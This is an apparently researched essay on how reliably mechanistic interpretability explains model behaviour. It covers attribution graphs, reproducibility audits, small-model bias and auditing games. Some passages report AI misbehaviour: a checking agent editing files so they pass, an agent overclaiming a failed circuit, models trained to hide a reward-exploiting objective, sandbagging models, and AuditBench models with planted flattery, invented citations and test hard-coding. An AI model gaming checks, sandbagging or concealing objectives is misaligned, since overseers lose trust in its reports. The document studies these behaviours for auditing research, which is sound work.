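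Error nodes sometimes prevent researchers from explaining a behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This failure matters because people who want to explain anomalies often have to work with unusual inputs.

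The graph also shows only active features, although an inactive feature may be what matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up an answer about someone when it has learned little more than their name, this may be because the "can't answer" features were wrongly suppressed, and a standard graph will leave them out.

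Worse, the graph may contain a route the model didn't use. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a cross-layer transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step connections that gives the same answer. A researcher could then conclude that a model had memorised "Dallas, Austin" when it had reasoned through Texas. The evidence comes from a toy model whose true circuit was known, with preliminary signs in real language models.

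Interventions in the original model partly guard against this. Ameisen and colleagues could predict an intervention's effects fairly well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers. They usually changed groups of features together, tried intervening at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Choosing the layer this way slightly biases the test towards favourable results, though they disclose it.

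Lindsey and colleagues count a prompt in the successful quarter if the graph gave them some satisfying insight, but they say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The share of prompts they could explain fully would be much smaller than a quarter, and may be zero.

Other groups have since built such graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Their work could provide a second success rate if someone also counts the prompts they could not explain.

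### Two audits of how researchers report their work

Some omissions can be detected from a project's code. In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built an AI system that reads a piece of interpretability research, runs its code and works through a checklist. They applied it to 30 pieces of research: ten published projects written by people, ten in which AI agents repeated known work, and ten in which AI agents investigated new questions.

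More than 90 per cent of the 30 failed at least one check on reproducibility. This figure overstates the problem, because the checks also penalise redundant code and errors that an agent later fixed, and because one failure in three runs was enough to count. The results for people and agents also differ in places.

| | Written by people (10) | Written by AI agents (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks passed on average | 78.9% | 75.0% for repeated work, 75.7% for new questions |
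| Main results include error bars or a statistical test | 6 of 10 | None |
| Example of an omission | Code for two reported analyses missing | Use of only 20 examples not mentioned |

The missing data-selection criterion in the last row was discovered when the checking system repeated an agent's study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms. The agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between its proposed circuit and the full model, but the checking system got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the checking system followed the written instructions and used them all. Nobody could have noticed this from the report. The undisclosed choice made the result worse, so it seems to have been a shortcut rather than an attempt to hide a poor result.

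Another agent, working on the sentences about Mary and John, found a circuit that achieved −4.2 per cent of the full model's performance, which means it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published answer from its training data. A failure like this enters the record as a success instead of going unpublished, and the formula doesn't account for such cases.

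The evidence from the human-written projects is weaker. One lacked the code for an analysis and a robustness test that its paper reports, and another had a notebook file that wouldn't open. Missing code makes a result harder to check, but it doesn't suggest that the authors suppressed a different one. The ten projects also aren't a random sample, and several are well known.

The checking system seems reasonably reliable. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they missed. But the reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each project had one reviewer. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the files it was meant to check so that they would pass.

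Three months later, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers leave out something else, the assumptions behind their claims about mechanisms. When researchers switch off a component and the behaviour changes, the change supports a claim about the mechanism only under certain assumptions, for example that the intervention didn't also activate another route through the network. Lin and Liu chose ten papers from four lines of research, and one person coded them.

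None of the ten papers had a section on its assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. The coder judged that seven contained nothing that could have counted against their causal claims. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as proof of the claim, and three more did so with caveats.

Some of these verdicts seem harsh, because a paper can deal with an assumption without having a section for it. The paper by Wang, Variengien and colleagues on indirect objects is among the seven, but the team deliberately looked for ways to make its circuit fail and reported the large gap it found. Lin and Liu also write that the team never engaged with the problem of parallel routes, but the team discovered the backup heads.

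Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, where such a section wouldn't be visible. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract partly disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu say their samples can't show how common the practice is.

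Neither audit can show how many attempts failed, because both examined only finished work. A paper with flawless code and a full list of assumptions could still report the only success in twenty attempts. The audits are relevant more indirectly, because researchers who don't state in advance what would count against a claim have more freedom to describe a disappointing result as a partial success. Fewer attempts will then look like failures, even to the people who made them.

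### Failures that do appear in print

Researchers do publish some negative results. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported negative results about sparse autoencoders, a method it had put a lot of work into. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request it had left out of the training examples. A linear probe worked almost perfectly, but classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Training autoencoders specifically on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as one tool among others.

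Several of the studies already described are also negative results of this kind. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders give plausible features even for random networks, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores depend on details of the method. Such papers attract attention because many people use the tools they criticise, so researchers have good reason to publish evidence that a popular method works less well than people think.

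A failed attempt to explain odd behaviour is harder to publish than a failed method. It interests fewer people, and a reader can't tell whether the problem was difficult or the researchers were unlucky. I would therefore expect a much smaller share of failed explanations to be published. If so, DeepMind's candour is weak evidence about how many anomalies researchers have quietly given up on.

Two workshops that have run since 2020, *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* and *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, explicitly invite papers about failures, although their scope is much wider than interpretability. They can help only if researchers write up work that didn't succeed, and in the study that Lee and Chauhan cite, most null results were never written up.

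Researchers have also reported failures in papers that were otherwise successful. Wang's team listed attention heads whose purpose they could only guess at. Ameisen and colleagues published the prompts on which their graphs were useless, and wrote about a multiple-choice question that "there's a lot we don't understand". Lindsey and colleagues described features in the model's late layers that become active just before a particular word and make that word less likely. One of them makes "Austin" less likely exactly when it is the probable answer. These features are common and may regulate the model's confidence, but the team doesn't know why there are so many or why they occur only late in the network.

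### Hendrycks and Hiscott against Potts

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had given little insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed the goal more than the researchers, arguing that a large model is a complex system, like a brain or the weather, and may be impossible to compress into an explanation that a person can grasp. They cited DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders as part of their evidence, and recommended working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the small parts.

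Potts, the Stanford researcher who later criticised Cammarata's essay, responded to such sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also in 2025. He thinks they underrate the field's achievements and that it is too early to give up on its more ambitious aims.

Published mechanistic work has explained some surprising behavior, so the "little insight" claim is false if it means that such work never has. Researchers predicted a new kind of mistake in GPT-2 small from its circuit, and repaired the repeated-word breakdown because they understood its cause. Removing a direction found inside one misaligned model made other misaligned models behave almost normally. That last case also fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's view fairly well, since a direction across many neurons is the kind of pattern they would like people to study.

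But the sceptics' argument is mainly about what all the effort has produced, and no list of successes can answer that. Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples "existence proofs", and the term fits most of the evidence on Potts's side, because it shows that explanation is possible, not that it is likely. The sceptics can list methods that disappointed people, but every new field has some of those. To find out which side is closer to the truth, we would need to know how many serious attempts there have been, and neither side has that number.

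### What a register of attempts would add

Medicine responded to the file-drawer problem with trial registries, where researchers announce a study before they know its result. Chauhan recommends databases of null results, mainly so that AI systems that do research don't learn from successes alone. A register for interpretability could be quite simple. A team starting work on an anomaly would record the date, model, behaviour, method and what it would accept as an explanation. Later it would add the outcome or the date it stopped.

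Dividing the successes by the entries would give s directly. Ten successes in fifty finished attempts would put it at 20 per cent, with a margin of about 11 points either way, already far narrower than the range in the table of invented fields. Checking which entries led to papers would give a and b, which one could use to roughly correct the older literature too, if publishing habits haven't changed too much. The entries would also help with estimating time lags, because a Kaplan–Meier estimate needs the open cases, and a register would include obscure ones as well as famous ones.

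Failures in a register would need to be sorted. Lee proposes three classes: attempts with a flawed method, sound attempts that found nothing, and attempts where nobody can tell which of these happened. The third class could be the largest in interpretability. When Lindsey and colleagues found no planned rhyme in half of their poems, their tool may have missed the planning, or there may have been none. They also say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their present methods would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

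A register would also have gaps. Researchers won't fill in a form before spending ten minutes on a graph, so it would have to cover projects rather than individual prompts. Companies may not want to disclose product behavior they can't explain. The register would also omit anomalies that nobody tries to explain, and it wouldn't show whether researchers pick the easy ones.

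## Do small, tractable settings make progress look greater than it is?

Critics of interpretability research say that most published successes come from small models and simple tasks, and that researchers chose these because they were tractable. They add that the same methods succeed less often on large models and realistic tasks. If they are right, readers of the published record will overestimate how well researchers can explain the models people use, even if every failure has been published.

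### Casper's critique

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most earlier work either explained simple behaviours in small models or gave only rough descriptions of complicated behaviours in larger ones. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, objected more broadly that researchers built papers around their best-looking examples, studied toy networks and toy tasks, relied on slow work by human experts, and had produced few tools that an engineer would choose.

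Casper's examples of cherry-picking apparently included the cat and car neuron that Cammarata reinterpreted in 2026. Casper thought the cars in the picture looked more like pool tables. He called the cat and car interpretation a great hypothesis, but said that a few striking images couldn't show it was complete. His caution now seems wise, whichever interpretation is right.

Casper also criticised the choice of tasks. Crossing out the repeated name gives the right answer for the sentences about Mary and John, so he made up a story in which it doesn't. Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to predict who gets roller skates from Bob. "Bob" and "Charlie" both occur twice, so crossing out repeated names leaves "Alice". GPT-2 small correctly predicted "Charlie", so the model can do something that the published circuit doesn't explain.

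More broadly, Casper argued that a person could easily guess the algorithm in all of these tasks. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down, so he expected failures in advanced systems to have less obvious causes.

Casper probably overstated how obvious the algorithms were. Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, later used modular addition as an example of a non-obvious algorithm, because researchers understood the network's trigonometric method only in retrospect. Casper also accepted that the work on modular addition and curve detectors left little room for doubt. He wanted exploratory research on toy problems to continue, but not to take up most of the field's effort.

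Some of this has changed since 2023. Programs now do much of the searching for circuits, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Anthropic has published attribution graphs of a commercial model. Researchers can also compare methods on shared benchmarks such as *MIB* (2025), which covers four models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters.

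The usefulness of the work to engineers shows less sign of change. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still lists simplified tasks and small models among the field's problems. It reports that 21.8 per cent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. It also cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

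### Do most studies use small models?

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, made the most useful count of how often interpretability papers study only weak models. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey of the field and kept 184 papers with experiments on openly downloadable transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from high-school biology to accounting, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that score below 40 per cent, although much better open models were available.

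The gap in size has also grown. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in these papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures support the critics, and in one respect they understate the use of small models, because the team excluded papers that used only custom models, which would include many toy networks. But the team also excluded papers that used only closed models, some of them very large. The 184 papers come from one survey's references, so they aren't a random sample. Most importantly, the team counted papers rather than successes, so the figures can't show whether researchers who used larger models failed more often.

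No similar count for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, and nobody seems to have counted the tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but tests them on four tasks that earlier circuit papers commonly used, including the sentences about Mary and John. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) still uses GPT-2 small for three of its tasks and a four-layer network without feed-forward blocks for another. The models may be getting larger while the tasks stay the same, but two papers are weak evidence of a trend.

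### Did researchers choose these settings because they were easy?

Small models are easier to study, but they also need less hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, GPT-2 small needs about a quarter of a gigabyte of memory, while a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte, spread over many processors. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that such engineering barriers account for part of the gap.

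Access also affects which models researchers study. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models, which a language model extracted from papers at two ICLR conferences. Most of the findings based on interventions concern open models, because researchers usually need a model's parameters to intervene on it.

Scientists in general use models much smaller than the ones developers are building. According to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), the average model built in 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists adopted. But in 2015 the average adopted model was 5.4 times as large as the average model built. Most of these scientists weren't trying to explain the models, so they had no reason to prefer ones that are easy to explain. A size gap between the models interpretability researchers study and the ones developers build is therefore weak evidence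 that the researchers were looking for easy cases.

The evidence about tasks is stronger, because researchers say they look for tractable ones. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple procedure solves it. Researchers also commonly require that the model already does the task well, as *MIB* and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* do. This requirement is sensible, since a model has no mechanism to find for an ability it lacks. But it excludes behaviour in which a model does badly or strangely, including many of the anomalies that people most want explained.

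If small models and simple tasks are easier to explain, the published record will make progress look greater than it is, whether researchers chose them to get results or to save money. The critics' argument therefore depends on whether these settings are easier, not on anyone's motives. To test whether they are, we need cases in which someone looked for a small model's result in larger models.

### Induction heads

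An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the score of the word that followed it. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text, for example, the head raises the score of "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. Researchers first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks.

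*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made a much larger claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use what it has read earlier in the prompt. One piece of evidence was that induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves, in both small and large models. In small models, switching the heads off also made in-context learning much worse. The paper states plainly that its evidence is stronger for small models than for large ones.

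The proposal nevertheless became the prevailing view of how models learn from a few examples in a prompt, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). The paper compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

To find function-vector heads, researchers give a model examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, but shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correctly matched examples. If the right translation becomes more likely, the head must carry information about the task.

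Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse. Few heads rank in the top 2 per cent for both, but in most of the models a typical function-vector head scores higher as an induction head than 90 per cent of all heads do. Yin and Steinhardt therefore switched off the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after ten examples, about as little as switching off random heads did. Switching off the strongest function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it severely. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

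A researcher who studied only the smallest model would have missed this. But Yin and Steinhardt think the confusion was due more to how in-context learning was measured than to model size. The 2022 paper measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrinks as models grow. Someone using this measure on a large model could have reached the same mistaken conclusion about few-shot learning.

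*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. It also found that models rely more on induction heads if developers add layers during training or run the same layers several times. So the importance of these heads depends on a model's design as well as its size. Real models have the same heads as toy networks, but the claim about what the heads are responsible for holds only in part in real models.

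### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) tested existing methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, roughly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The team chose the task of answering MMLU questions with the letter of the right option, which smaller versions of the model could not do.

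| Parameters | Correct when scored by letter | Correct when scored by the text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter version has apparently learned a few of the answers but can't match them to their letters, so nobody could have found the matching mechanism by studying it.

The search for relevant components went well. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one feed-forward block, or 5,200 components in total. The team calculated how much each one directly raises the score of the correct letter. Just 45 of them, less than 1 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When the researchers inserted the activations of these 45 from one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

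They could also describe part of the process. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching label (A, B, C or D) and raise its score.

The team had difficulty working out what the correct-letter heads detect. They found that three dimensions were enough to describe how a head picks out a label, with the four labels at the corners of a tetrahedron. They guessed that these dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the explanation should still work when the labels change.

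| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C, D | A third to a half of the effect remains |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of A, B, C, D | The heads seem to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla does the task badly |

So the heads seem to combine general information about list position with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues call their explanation partial. They also couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct effect had a much smaller effect overall.

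The team restricted the study to six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, and didn't explain how the model works out which option is correct, which is the harder half of the task. Two years later, Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a multiple-choice question also left this step unexplained.

Researchers could find the important components in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but working out exactly what those components compute was difficult in both models. This doesn't show that explanations get worse with size, because the GPT-2 small circuit for the Mary and John sentences was incomplete too. Critics can still point out that even the larger model was studied on a simple task.

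### Large models since 2025

Some recent evidence suggests that mechanisms carry over from small models to larger ones and from one task to another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a 2024 study of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual components changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed stable and tended to recur at every size. In GPT-2 Medium, another group found that the circuit for indirect objects shared about 78 per cent of its most important heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, which looks quite different. But 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and both tasks are simple.

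Emergent misalignment is a better example for the optimists because it shows that features in large models are sometimes fairly easy to find. Researchers found and tested a feature behind the bad behaviour of GPT-4o, a large commercial model, within four months. Small networks can also pose hard problems, as researchers have argued for over five years about why tiny ones grok.

Lindsey and colleagues succeeded with attribution graphs on only about a quarter of prompts. There is no comparable success rate for a small model, so nobody can say how much of the difficulty comes from the model's size.

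Simple tasks also cause problems in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an automatic search in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The search found a circuit that was faithful to two tasks when it used an equal mixture of them, but not when it used only one. A circuit found on a narrow set of sentences may therefore be a poor guide to what the model does with other sentences, as Casper's story about the roller skates also suggested.

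Some methods need so much computing power that researchers may be unable to test them on large models at all. Barez and colleagues report that the transcoders behind attribution graphs can take thousands of hours of processor time to train for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider the method impractical for the largest models. The largest open model in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' comparison has 405 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues describe a trade-off in which efficient methods such as probes give only a coarse understanding, while detailed ones such as circuit discovery can need more computing power than is practical.

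This trade-off helps to reconcile the cases. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues needed only to find a feature that controls misaligned answers in GPT-4o, whereas researchers who analyse modular addition want the whole algorithm. The critics' claim that success doesn't carry over is therefore most convincing for complete, step-by-step explanations, and much less so for finding a feature or direction that controls a behaviour. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on a few well-known cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a review from February 2026, still calls it uncertain whether techniques developed on smaller models work on the most advanced ones.

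### How the mix changes the average

Suppose that researchers succeed in 60 per cent of attempts in small settings and 15 per cent in large ones. These figures are invented, as are all the others in this example. The overall success rate depends on w, the share of attempts in small settings:

overall rate = w × small rate + (1 − w) × large rate

Suppose attempts to explain a model's behaviour succeed 60 per cent of the time in small settings and 15 per cent of the time in large models. If 80 per cent of published attempts are in small settings, the overall success rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 15, or 51 per cent. But a company or regulator cares mostly about large models. If only 5 per cent of the questions it needs answered concern small settings, the success rate on its questions is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 15, or about 17 per cent.

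The size of the overstatement is the difference between the two mixes multiplied by the difference between the two success rates:

overstatement = (0.80 − 0.05) × (60 − 15) ≈ 34 percentage points

If methods work equally well on small and large models, progress isn't overstated, however many papers study small ones, so counting those papers can't settle the question. In this table, the success rate on small models stays at 60 per cent and only the rate on large models changes.

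| Success rate in large settings | Overall rate, published mix | Overall rate, practical mix | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 40% | 56% | 41% | 15 |
| 15% | 51% | 17% | 34 |
| 5% | 49% | 8% | 41 |

The published rate falls by only 11 points as the practical rate falls from 60 per cent to 8, so a reader who knew only the published average could easily miss the difference between a field that can explain large models and one that nearly always fails to.

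A shift from small settings to large ones can also hide progress. Suppose researchers first made 90 per cent of their attempts in small settings, and succeeded in 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the large ones. Their overall success rate was 55 per cent. Later they split their attempts equally, and succeed in 65 per cent of the small ones and 20 per cent of the large ones. They have improved at both, but their overall rate has fallen to 42.5 per cent because a larger share of their attempts are now in large settings, where success is less common.

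Reporting success rates separately for small settings and large models would remedy this, but nobody seems to have the numbers. The closest thing to a real rate for a large model comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they chose those prompts themselves.

### What toy problems are good for

One reader who defended toy problems against Casper pointed out that they cost little, so more people can work on them and try again quickly, and that they let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time. A new method often works badly at first, and nobody would spend a large budget on it until someone had improved it on a small problem. If it later fails on larger models, researchers can drop it.

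Some toy problems also have known answers. Korznikov and colleagues chose the true features themselves, and could not otherwise have shown that autoencoders missed most of them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* similarly uses InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that each come with a record of the computation they are supposed to perform.

Even when a network is small, researchers who train it in the normal way still have to discover the algorithm it learned. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, such as modular addition or combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. Researchers published an explanation in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete.

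Toy problems are good at exposing bad methods. If an autoencoder fails to recover the known features in artificial data, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, which has far more features, all of them unknown. Recovering every feature would be weaker evidence for the method than failure is against it, because the artificial data might lack whatever makes real models difficult.

Studying small problems is defensible when researchers use them to validate a method and then test it on a large model. Lieberum and colleagues did this with methods from earlier work on small transformers, and reported where their explanation stopped working. Cammarata also examined language models before extending his claim about image classifiers to them.

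Small settings make progress look greater than it is when people treat a toy result as progress on large models. Many researchers accepted superposition as the explanation for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars after experiments on toy networks, although nobody had shown it in that neuron. Wang and colleagues present their circuit in GPT-2 small as evidence that "a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". The circuit does show that a person can analyse a natural behaviour in some detail, but results from a model with 117 million parameters are weak evidence about one a thousand times larger. *MIB* warns that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from models that have seen more data.

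Even without access to a huge model, researchers can partly test whether findings from small models hold in larger ones. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes. It recommends families such as Pythia, whose developers released versions from different random starting points and stages of training. Yin and Steinhardt used seven sizes of Pythia and found that induction heads mattered less for few-shot learning as the models grew.

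## How do researchers fare when someone else chooses the problem?

Researchers who choose their own problems can pick easy ones and leave their failures unreported. An organiser can prevent both by training a network to do something odd, asking other people to identify it, and reporting every result. Successes and failures then have the same chance of publication in the file-drawer formula, so the published success rate equals the true one. The organiser also knows the right answer, so explanations can be checked against it instead of being judged by how plausible they sound.

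Since 2023, these tests have grown from two tiny networks to collections of dozens of language models.

### Two networks with secret rules

Casper disliked the field's toy tasks partly because the people who solved them had also chosen them. In February 2023 he posted two problems, the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges. For each, he had trained a small network on examples labelled by a secret rule, and solvers had to work out the rule from the network. The solvers hadn't chosen the problems, though Casper admits in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the networks were toys too.

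Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn began work on both of Casper's problems at a hackathon. Later that year they solved the first problem and, nearly a month later, the second, with reservations. Casper had expected both to take longer to solve.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper told solvers that the rule was simple and gave them one image, a 1, as a clue. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describe how they plotted the activations of a layer with 200 neurons. The points formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along the two arms. The neurons behind one arm responded to images resembling the clue, and those behind the other to images resembling its negative, with black and white swapped. This suggested giving each image a score:

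score = sum over all pixels of x × (c − 0.5)

Here x is the brightness of a pixel in the image and c is the brightness of the same pixel in the clue, both on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Images with very high or very low scores go in one class and the rest in the other. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images.

Casper's own rule used the distance between the image and the clue, measured as the sum of their differences in brightness. If the clue were purely black and white, that distance would equal a constant minus twice the score, and the two rules could sort every image identically. They differ only because the digit has some grey pixels.

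Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their account of the mechanism, in which 48 neurons detect the clue, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. Ablating the 31 reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images resembling the negative but barely changed it on images resembling the clue. In a stricter test, they replaced every neuron's activation with its activation on a different image that, if their account was right, should have had the same effect. The network gave the same answer 93 to 94 per cent of the time.

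Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he regretted giving the clue, because one person had used it to find the rule by playing with the network, without analysing its internals.

The second network, a one-layer transformer, classified pairs of numbers. The labels came from a short program with several conditions, involving square roots and a remainder after division by 8. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made a strong case that the network did almost all of its computation in the embeddings and very little in attention. They didn't recover the program, and argued that nobody realistically could from the network alone. The network seemed to classify each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs, without using a simple algorithm. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". The solution didn't explain why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries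 between the classes.

If a network can learn a behaviour without learning the rule behind it, researchers may understand the network well and still have no simple algorithm to report. Casper concluded that people should expect very limited progress from attempts to explain realistic models thoroughly. He also had theoretical reasons, but one tiny network is weak evidence for such a broad claim, particularly when the other network did contain a simple algorithm.

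Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore solved one problem fully and one partly. Several other people told Casper that they were stuck, and he couldn't count those who gave up without writing to him, so the success rate among everyone who tried is unknown.

### A model with a secret objective

In an auditing game, researchers investigate a model to which another team has deliberately given a fault. In one that Anthropic reported in March 2025, the model had learned to exploit the biases of its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to avoid revealing that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. With so few teams, a 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent.

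People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that replay it as often as needed. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts would do about as well, if somebody could always recognise the right answer:

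1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 0.43

The agents could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Anthropic found that the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. In one run, an agent's analysis of the internals suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. The game is therefore good evidence that internal analysis can help, but not that it would have been enough by itself. Outsiders who audit a company's model can seldom search its training data. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so their scores may be too high.

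Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried a different approach on an open copy of the game's model. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra parameters, trained on many models with known quirks, that makes a model describe its own habits. Asked 100 general questions, the copy with the adapter reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. It never mentioned the objective that linked them, so an auditor would have learned much of what the model did but not why.

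Auditors did worse in a later game, in which the UK's AI Security Institute used models that deliberately did badly on tests (called "sandbagging"). According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of the ten detection methods, including some that examined the models' internals, reliably identified the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Games with one or two models can't show how much success depends on what the organisers planted. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to discourage the models from admitting to it, so there are four models for each behaviour.

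The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After investigating a model, it makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, which is a fairly generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. The baseline agent could only converse with the model. Some of the other sets included a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent to use.

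| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the agent has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that another program has already run | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

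The three best tools don't look inside the model. Five others, known as white-box tools, read or change its activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, these raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, agents with white-box tools did nearly 4 points worse on average than agents that only conversed. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

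Some of these failures were due to the agents, which often ignored a useful tool, followed false leads from a noisy one, or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. For example, one hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence, so the low scores partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5 as an investigator.

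Shenoy and colleagues then gave the agent their introspection adapter and reported a success rate of 59 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0 per cent for their own best tool, which would make the adapter's lead negligible. The adapter also provides no information about the model's internal mechanisms, because its output is the model's own description of its behaviour.

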